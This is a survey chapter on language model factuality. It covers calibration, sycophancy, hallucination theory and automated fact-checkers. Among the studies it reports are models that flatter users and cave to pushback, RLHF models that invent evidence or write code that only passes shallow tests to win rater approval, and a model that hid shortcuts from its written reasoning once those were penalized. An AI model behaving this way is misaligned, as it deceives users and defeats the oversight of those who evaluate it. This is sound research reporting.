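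In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for random digits and other random values, changing the temperature, top-p or top-k one at a time. No setting produced draws that passed a statistical test for matching the requested distribution. High temperatures brought the results somewhat closer, but above 2 the models increasingly failed to give a valid answer. Base models' draws were far more even. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit between 6% and 14%, whereas the version tuned for reasoning gave 69% to the digit 3.

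This matters when a model has to be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't guess which. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time if the choice were perfectly random, but one who knew the models' tendencies would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Developers using the most capable models can avoid this problem by supplying a random number, which those models could reliably turn into the required choice.

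A higher temperature helps in some tasks. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played a game that calls for choosing each of two actions with a certain probability. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's average error from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points when the prompt stated the strategy. But Nemotron picked the less likely action in about 37% of replies at every temperature, because it favoured whichever action had a particular name.

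Raising the sampling temperature can make text more varied, but not always in the right way. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model's text roughly the same entropy as the training data, but the text matched the data less well in other respects. On programming problems, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that a temperature of 2.6 let a model solve more problems in 100 attempts. Further training designed to increase variety let the model solve still more, with solutions that differed more in structure.

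Changing the prompt is often more effective. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking the model for five answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers at once worked about as well. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery made its metaphors much more varied in their embeddings, but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. Much of the variety therefore seems to survive tuning and to be accessible with the right prompt.

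### Confidence after tuning

A calibration curve shows whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To draw one, researchers group answers by the probability the model gave them, then plot the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average probability. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line, and overconfidence puts the curve below it. One common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps:

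error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives half its answers a probability of 95% and gets 80% of those right. It gives the other half a probability of 65% and gets 60% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.10.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007 before tuning and 0.074 after. The two versions scored almost the same on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, 73.7% and 74.0%. Tuning made the probabilities less reliable without noticeably changing how much the model knew. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF, describes the same pattern more generally, with tuning skewing probability towards the likelier answers.

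A suitably higher temperature can correct a tuned model's overconfidence if tuning has sharpened all its probabilities by about the same amount. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models expressed in words was often better calibrated than their probabilities.

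Open-ended answers need a different measure because the same claim can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated, but models tuned with reinforcement learning were systematically miscalibrated. So the GPT-4 result extends to other models and to open-ended questions.

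The number-choice measurements from 2026 test confidence with a request for a random number from 1 to 30. The request gives no reason to prefer any number, so giving 17 a probability of 99.96% is no more justified than giving it 3%. Repeated sampling is therefore a poor way to find out how sure a tuned model should be, because twenty identical answers may show only that tuning has narrowed the distribution.

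### Agreeing with the user

Preference training has made models more truthful by some measures. InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA roughly doubled, and GPT-4 improved considerably on the same test after RLHF. But the same training can reward false answers when raters prefer answers that confirm their own opinions.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

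The researchers then looked for the cause in about 15,000 human comparisons of the kind used to train reward models. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction of a misconception 95% of the time. But the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and only some kinds of sycophancy increased during it, so preference training can't be the only cause.

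In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Changing an answer under pressure isn't always bad, because the user may be right. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counts good and bad changes separately. The researchers challenged answers by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. In 44% of all cases they went from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 15% from a right answer to a wrong one. The models' accuracy may have improved overall, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told whether a change was a correction or a new error.

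Advice on personal matters can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In their experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted them more. Training on such ratings will make a model more sycophantic unless another part of the reward counteracts this.

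### Convincing the raters

Even raters who want the truth can reward a wrong answer if it is hard to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or each solution to a programming problem. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could compare the raters' approval with them.

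After RLHF, raters approved of the models' work more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programming problems. The reading model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to try, even when it was wrong. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but a convincing wrong answer earned the same approval as a right one. The models were small and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. More capable models would be right more often, but their mistakes might also be harder to find.

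*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asks whether such training changes what a model believes or only what it asserts. The researchers estimated a model's belief from the probabilities it gave when answering a multiple-choice question about a fact, then compared this with what it told a user. They defined a "bullshit index":

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and assertion|

An index of 0 means that a model's assertions follow its beliefs exactly, and 1 means that they are unrelated. Because the index uses an absolute value, a model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score 0. The researchers designed it this way to distinguish lying from indifference.

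In one test, where an assistant recommended products to a shopper, RLHF raised the index from 0.38 to 0.67. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 21% of cases before RLHF and 85% after. Its multiple-choice answers still reflected the information available to it. The training had therefore weakened the link between the assistant's beliefs and its claims more than it had damaged the beliefs. Misleading but literally true statements also became more common, and checking each sentence against a source would miss them.

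### Is a language model indifferent to truth?

The title of that study comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*. They reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model is trying to perceive the world and sometimes fails. They argue that the process is the same whether the output is true or false, because the program's purpose is to produce text that looks human-written.

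"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, and the paper argues that ChatGPT's output is at least that. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Whether ChatGPT's output is hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions, which the paper leaves more open.

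One objection is that only something capable of caring about truth can be indifferent to it. A broken thermometer gives false readings, but it isn't bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues can answer that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, which makes the charge easier to defend but also weaker. A working thermometer lacks that concern too, and its readings are still useful. It matters more to a reader whether the way an instrument works makes its output depend on the facts.

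A language model's output does depend on the facts to some degree, because its training documents are mostly accurate and raters sometimes notice errors. *Machine Bullshit* suggests that this degree can change. If predicting words were enough to cause indifference, the index should have been high before RLHF, but the correlation between belief and assertion was then about 0.62. A defender of the charge of indifference could reply that the "beliefs" in that study are probabilities learned from text, so a model that reports them faithfully may still be wrong about the world. Both points can be true, since preference training can change how closely assertions follow a model's stored information, whether or not that information is correct.

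### Penalizing words and changing conduct

Training a model to stop making an unwanted statement doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour behind it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

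The penalty made the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. A developer who counted only the admissions would have concluded that the training had worked. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, a reward for careful-sounding answers can teach a model to write "I may be mistaken" more often, whether or not it gets better at recognizing its mistakes.

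## Checking finished answers against sources, from 2022

Training and sampling settings change how often a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". An output check begins after the model has written the sentence. A program called a checker compares the sentence with evidence from outside the model's weights, such as an atlas entry, and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecided. The verdict doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write the sentence. If the atlas names Canberra, the checker returns "contradicted" whether the model writes "Sydney" in 51% of its answers or in 5%.

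| | Shaping | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Probabilities learned from documents, reference answers and ratings | The finished sentence and a source outside the weights |
| When it acts | Before or during the draw of each token | After the sentence exists |
| Effect on a particular claim | Makes it more or less likely, along with many others | Gives a verdict on it |
| Absorbing a new fact | Takes more training | Takes an updated source |

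Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. A model whose training documents end in 2021 will keep writing "Nur-Sultan". Correcting the model's weights takes further training, which can damage its recall of other facts, while a checker needs only a current page to catch the error. Rules that force a model's output into a valid format also shape what it says without checking whether it is true. A rule that requires a city name would accept "Sydney" as the capital of Australia as readily as "Canberra".

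### How a checker works

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early checker from Google for text from any language model. It illustrates the checker's steps with a passage claiming that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes.

1. **Split.** A language model writes questions that cover each point in the passage, such as how often the nostrils switch. Most later checkers split the text into separate claims instead.
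2. **Retrieve.** The program searches Google for each question, cuts the top five pages into stretches of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant stretch. Here it is a report of a study that found a switch about every two hours.
3. **Judge.** A language model works out what answer the passage implies and what answer the evidence implies, then compares them. In this case they disagree.
4. **Revise or withhold.** RARR changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest alone. Other systems delete the claim, attach a warning or decline to answer.

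Splitting an answer into claims matters because one sentence can be partly right. Each claim also has to make sense alone, since "She won it twice" can't be checked without knowing who she is and what she won. Language models do this splitting reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers and found one distorted claim and three missing ones.

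The judging step prevents needless changes. When Gao and colleagues removed it, a general remark about ships' ballast water led the program to rewrite a sentence about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, although the remark didn't contradict the sentence.

Human raters then assessed how many sentences the retrieved evidence fully backed. For answers that PaLM, a large Google model, gave to factual questions, RARR raised the share from 35% to 43%, and 90% of its revisions fully kept the original meaning. An older editing program reached 48% but fully kept the meaning in only 16% of cases, often because it cut the passage to a single sentence. Most sentences still lacked full backing after RARR's revisions, partly because RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for.

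Correcting one claim can also leave the text inconsistent. In a passage about whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five, RARR correctly changed the number of fingers on each hand from five to four but left the conclusion that one hand was enough.

### FActScore, SAFE and the cost of checking

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used claim-by-claim checking to measure how accurate a model is:

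score = supported claims / all claims

"FActScore" (2023) evaluated biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems. Paid freelancers compared every claim with Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those by Perplexity, which searches the web before it writes. When two freelancers checked the same biography, they agreed on 88–96% of claims, depending on the system. Checking a biography cost $4 because there were many claims to check, with averages ranging from 26 to 41 per biography across the systems.

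To avoid this cost, Min and colleagues built a program that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to judge whether each claim is true. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. The score can be this close even if the program misjudges more than 2% of claims, because opposite errors cancel out. If it wrongly rejects ten true claims and wrongly accepts ten false ones, the score is exactly right. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small LLaMA model did, but most of its mistakes went in the same direction, so the small model often gave a more accurate score.

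SAFE, from 2024, extended this approach beyond Wikipedia. It splits an answer into claims, sends several Google queries about each claim, and judges it from the snippets, the few lines of text Google shows with each result. This costs little, but snippets often lack context. In an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive snippets led SAFE to mark as true the claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. A newer checker that sends one query and processes the top five results more carefully got this right and agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did.

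### How accurate checkers are in 2026

Long research reports are harder to check than biographies because the evidence for one claim may be spread over several scientific papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from such reports, counting both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly. Its precision and recall imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have been more accurate. SAFE approved only 41% of the supported claims because it often found no snippet that confirmed them.

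The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, asks detailed questions about each one, and searches again if the evidence is too thin. It was right on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, so a report with several hundred claims would cost hundreds of dollars to check. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. These accuracy figures may be too high, because human experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reviewing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts.

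Checkers can make errors in judging evidence as well as in retrieving it. The benchmark LLM-AggreFact supplies the evidence, and the checker decides whether a document supports a claim. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it flags, so a checker that accepted every claim would score 50%.

The best systems score about 79.5%. One of them, described in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), sends each claim to two models from different companies. It also sends the claim to a third model unless both are confident that the document supports it. The system counts a contradiction only if two models agree. On average across 11 datasets, with 29,320 claims in total, it kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells this system,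 but they released its verdict on every claim, so others can recalculate the score. The best single model on the leaderboard did equally well.

Results vary greatly with the material. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 91% on steps in chains of reasoning but 60% on answers to specialists' questions, on which every leading system does about as badly. On summaries of news articles, it detected 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its models alone detected 21. Much of this gain came from checking the summaries one sentence at a time, which made a single wrong detail easier to spot.

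### What checking does to the error rate

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 20 of which are false. A checker flags 80% of the false claims and mistakenly flags 10% of the true ones. The system withholds every flagged claim.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged and withheld | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Passed | 72 | 4 | 76 |

The error rate falls from 20% to 4 in 76, or about 5%, at the cost of eight true claims. In general, if f is the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims the checker catches, and a the share of true claims it wrongly flags,

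error rate after checking = f × (1 − c) / [f × (1 − c) + (1 − f) × (1 − a)]

If we applied GauntletScore's average rates and treated unsupported claims as false, the error rate would fall to 6.5% and the system would withhold between 14 and 15 true claims.

Revising flagged claims keeps all 100 but can make true claims false. If the program corrects all 16 false claims it flagged but introduces errors into the eight true ones it flagged, 12 of the 100 claims end up false.

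False alarms make up a larger share of flags as models improve. If only two of the 100 claims are false, the same checker flags 1.6 false claims and 9.8 true ones on average, so about six out of seven flags are mistakes. People who review the flags may start ignoring them.

### Searching before writing

Many assistants retrieve documents and place them in the context before they answer. An atlas entry there would probably raise Canberra's logit well above Sydney's. The entry shapes the answer, but no program compares the finished sentence with it. RARR retrieves evidence after the text is written, so it can check what the model wrote.

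Models don't always stick to the documents they receive. Perplexity described a baseball player as "Pitcher of the Year", although Wikipedia listed him as pitcher of the week. Its citations didn't indicate accuracy either, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one. The problem persists in much newer models. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from October 2026 that measures how often models hallucinate when summarizing a supplied document. The rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

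Research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports with citations, also tend to make mixed evidence sound conclusive. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured this tendency in seven systems. For each main conclusion in a report, one program collected supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A language model then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

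Every system scored 3 or more on at least 22% of its conclusions, and Gemini Deep Research did so on 85–93%. One report described one design for image-generating models as more promising than its rival, although the cited papers showed that this held only under certain conditions. A checker that looks for any supporting source could approve the claim, because some sources supported it. A language model assigned the scores, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

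### Choosing among several drafts

A system can also have a model write several drafts and use a checker to choose one. Each verdict is an output check, but the selection changes how often users see each answer, much as training would, without changing the weights. (Developers can also use the verdicts as rewards in training, which does change them.)

Suppose the imagined model, which names Canberra 34% of the time, keeps writing drafts until one passes the checker from the example above. About 31% of its drafts are correct and pass (0.34 × 0.9), and about 13% are wrong and pass (0.66 × 0.2). So about 70% of the drafts that pass are correct, about twice the model's usual accuracy.

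Allowing more drafts doesn't improve this figure, but it raises the chance that at least one draft passes, from 44% with one to 94% with five. The calculation also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent from draft to draft, but a checker with a faulty atlas might approve "Sydney" every time.

### Checking a model against itself

When no suitable source is available, a self-check can judge a finished claim using only the model that wrote it. Like an output check, it happens after the claim is written and gives a result for that particular claim, but it uses no outside evidence.

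*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tests whether a passage agrees with other passages the model writes from the same prompt. The idea is that a model will tend to repeat facts it has learned and vary details it makes up. In tests on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, the method detected errors better than the other methods tested, but its most accurate version required a lot of computation.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much a model's answers to the same question disagree. They sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. If five answers name Sydney, four name Canberra and one names Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.36 bits, however each answer is worded. Treating ten different wordings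 as ten different answers would give 3.32 bits.

To evaluate the method, they took random pairs of one right and one wrong answer and measured how often the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty score. Guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, while a model's estimate of its own knowledge averaged 0.70. To get that estimate, the researchers showed the model its answer beside some alternatives, asked whether the answer was true, and read off the probability of the token "True".

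Self-checks that sample several answers often take five to ten times as much computation as producing one answer, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Decoding Memories*. Their method makes the sampling up to three times faster by reusing computation when answers begin with the same words. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, avoid the extra samples by averaging the entropy of the next-token distributions over a single answer.

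### Why consistent errors escape

A model can give the same false answer in every sample. When raters believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, preference training raised the imagined model's probability for "Sydney" to 89%. At a temperature of 0.5, this becomes 99%, and if ten answers were sampled, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them named Sydney. Semantic entropy would then be zero, just as it would be if all ten named Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant for errors that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample, not for misconceptions learned from the training documents.

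Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as a wrong greedy answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, on the measure where guessing scores 0.5. Some of this drop is true by definition, because answers that all mean the same have no semantic entropy. But classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers also did worse on self-consistent errors, with the score falling from 0.92 to 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

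Such errors can make up most of a model's mistakes. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of tasks. All sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, with the lowest share on ambiguous trivia and the highest on summaries of invented financial texts. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored only 0.48 to 0.62, close to guessing.

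This doesn't prove that semantic entropy has become less useful since 2024, because Pawar and colleagues used different tasks and a simpler way of grouping answers. But tuning that narrows a model's range of answers would be expected to make it less useful. The models' token probabilities revealed some of the consistent errors but missed many. Depending on the task, 21–56% of these errors had a lower uncertainty score than the typical correct answer.

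### Do the weights count as evidence?

Calderon and colleagues' tests suggest that a strong model's weights contain nearly all the facts in Wikipedia. If so, it might seem that the model could check its own claims from memory instead of consulting Wikipedia.

Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to check the claims in biographies written by language models. Without sources, ChatGPT estimated that 90% of the claims in its own biographies were true, while the human score was 58%. Its estimate fell to 65% when it was given passages from Wikipedia. For InstructGPT's biographies, the passages lowered the estimate from 82% to 48%, much closer to the human score of 42.5%.

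Today's models store much more factual information. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, used GPT-5-mini to generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles without sources, then checked a random sample of claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. They found that 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted, and 30.5% were undecided because the evidence was insufficient. This is a good result for a model working from memory, and it partly supports the objection.

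Memory can also correct some errors, because a new prompt may bring out a fact that the model stored but failed to recall. But if the weights store a mistake, the model will often repeat it when asked again. An atlas can be wrong too, since people write it, but its errors don't come from the model's weights, and readers can inspect and correct it.

### Wrong or missing sources

A checker can turn a true statement into a false one. RARR once checked a correct statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC. It found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. Gao and colleagues generally avoid the term "fact-checking" for their method because a source that supports a claim may itself be wrong.

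The wording of a search can also determine which source a checker finds. RARR's developers compared two ways of checking the statement that California produces the most peaches in the US. Searching for the statement itself found an article that repeated it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California. The developers present the neutral question as a protection against confirmation bias, and it probably is in general. But California still grows far more peaches than South Carolina, so here searching for the statement gave the right answer.

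A fact-checking system has to decide how to treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The error rate of GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia would be 1.2% if all its undecided claims were true and nearly 32% if they were all false. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main problem is missing evidence about obscure subjects rather than false claims. In one article about an annual conference, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and a wider search supported five of the other six. But models also make the most mistakes on obscure subjects. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, although all of them had Wikipedia pages. Saeed and Razniewski accept that some undecided claims may be plausible inventions.

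How much a claim's absence from a source proves depends on how complete the source is. Wikipedia omits most true facts about most people, so a claim's absence from it proves little, but a citation missing from a full register of court decisions is probably false. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a US federal court penalized three lawyers after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious, which a search for the case names would have shown.

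### Errors that the writer and checker share

The checker's language model may have learned the same misconceptions as the model that wrote the text. Suppose half of the 20 false claims in the earlier example come from shared misconceptions, and the checker catches only 40% of those but still catches 80% of the rest. It then misses eight false claims instead of four, and the error rate after checking is 10% instead of 5%.

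Using a different model as the checker reduces this risk. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding signals from a second model improved their error detectors, even when that model was small. The overlap may be greater between models with more similar training. The 9.6% also excludes cases where the second model repeated the error only some of the time.

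Adding more models to an already strong one has limited value. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore's combination of three models had a balanced accuracy of 80.0%, and the third model alone had 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination kept more supported claims but caught fewer unsupported ones.

Human review doesn't reliably remove errors that the reviewer and a checking program share. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, including hidden test claims with known answers, most of them containing a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from checking programs, they judged 90.9% correctly. They corrected many of their own mistakes when a program's verdict was right, and usually didn't adopt its verdict when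 it was wrong. But when a specialist and the program had both misjudged a claim, the review never corrected the mistake.

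## Why models guess, and training them on checked answers

When language models lack a relevant fact, they often give a plausible answer instead of writing "I don't know", which makes much more work for a checker. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because he was born in the autumn.

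### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will write some falsehoods even if every document in its training data is true. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Other documents don't help determine whether such a statement is true.

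Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 posts about lunches, and 200 of them state a fact that no other post mentions. A 1953 statistical rule based on an idea of Alan Turing's estimates that about 20% of future posts will state facts missing from the collection. A model that matches real text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

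The simplest form of the result, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. To measure miscalibration, one groups statements by the probability the model gives them, then compares each group's total probability under the model with the group's share of real text. The last two terms are tiny if n is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.

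The proof assumes a simplified world in which documents come independently from a fixed source, each document contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary and that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely than another to be true, though a weaker version of the bound relaxes this last condition. Real facts are often more orderly. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and make fewer false statements about lunch.

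The bound differs greatly between kinds of fact. If half of all lunch posts state a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of its statements about lunches. Titles of research articles usually appear in several places, such as indexes and the authors' websites, so the bound gives no reason to expect invented titles. Models were still notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model has to fit many other kinds of information into the same weights.

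The names of capital cities also appear many times, so the bound doesn't explain why the imagined model writes "Sydney". That error comes from documents that repeat a misconception, and the proof assumes that all the documents are true.

### Is guessing inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala say that falsehoods are not inevitable, although the title of their 2023 paper suggests they are. The bound applies only to calibrated models, and a model can avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. A model makes no false statements if it always writes "I don't know" or if it recites true training documents at random. In the lunch example, the reciting model would be miscalibrated by about 20 percentage points, because it gives no probability to new facts. Kalai and colleagues add a more useful example, a program that answers questions with a calculator and a database and writes "I don't know" to everything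 else.

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They defined hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the correct answer, so "I don't know" would presumably count as hallucination. If so, their result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one above, because a model that can't answer everything correctly can still avoid asserting falsehoods.

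Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The theorem is therefore about departures from the documents, and it applies to truth only under the assumption that the documents contain every fact and no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that they would expect errors in the documents to raise the rate of falsehoods further, which is reasonable but not part of the proof.

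Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they could control. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the previous one, using lists of a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false lists can be lower than the share of facts seen only once because miscalibration also rose.

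They then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, because the model moved probability from uncertain statements to those it had seen most often. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though ordinary training would have kept improving it. With two GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end made hallucination worse, while repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8–10%.

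These experiments support the general relationship, but they used small, old models, and Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality itself. The experiments are also not fully independent of the theory, because the journal that published them lists two reviewers with the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues generalized the bound by connecting writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are false ones drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. If F is the number of possible false statements, one accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/F, and rejects it otherwise. They proved that

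error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements / F) − δ

Here δ measures a form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and the share of real text those statements account for.

The test can make two kinds of mistake, and each corresponds to errors in the model's writing. It can accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2F) of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability above 1/F, which is at least twice as much. The test can also reject a true statement. The rejected statements have some total probability in real text, and a calibrated model has to give them the same total. The model gives each true statement among them at most 1/F, so true statements account for little of that total and the rest goes to false ones.

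A birthday example shows how close the bound can be to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model knows nothing about when someone was born and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, and 1/365 is less than 1/364, so the test rejects every date. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so the test's error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

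For arbitrary facts, the new theorem gives much the same result as the old one, but it covers prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. It also gives a useful bound for birthdays, where the 2023 formula would subtract 300/364, or 0.82, from the share of birthdays that appear only once in training, leaving almost nothing. The new formula subtracts only 2/364 and a term that shrinks as the training data grows. If 20% of the birthdays in a billion training examples appeared only once, a calibrated model would get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can come very close to this limit, so no general bound could be much higher.

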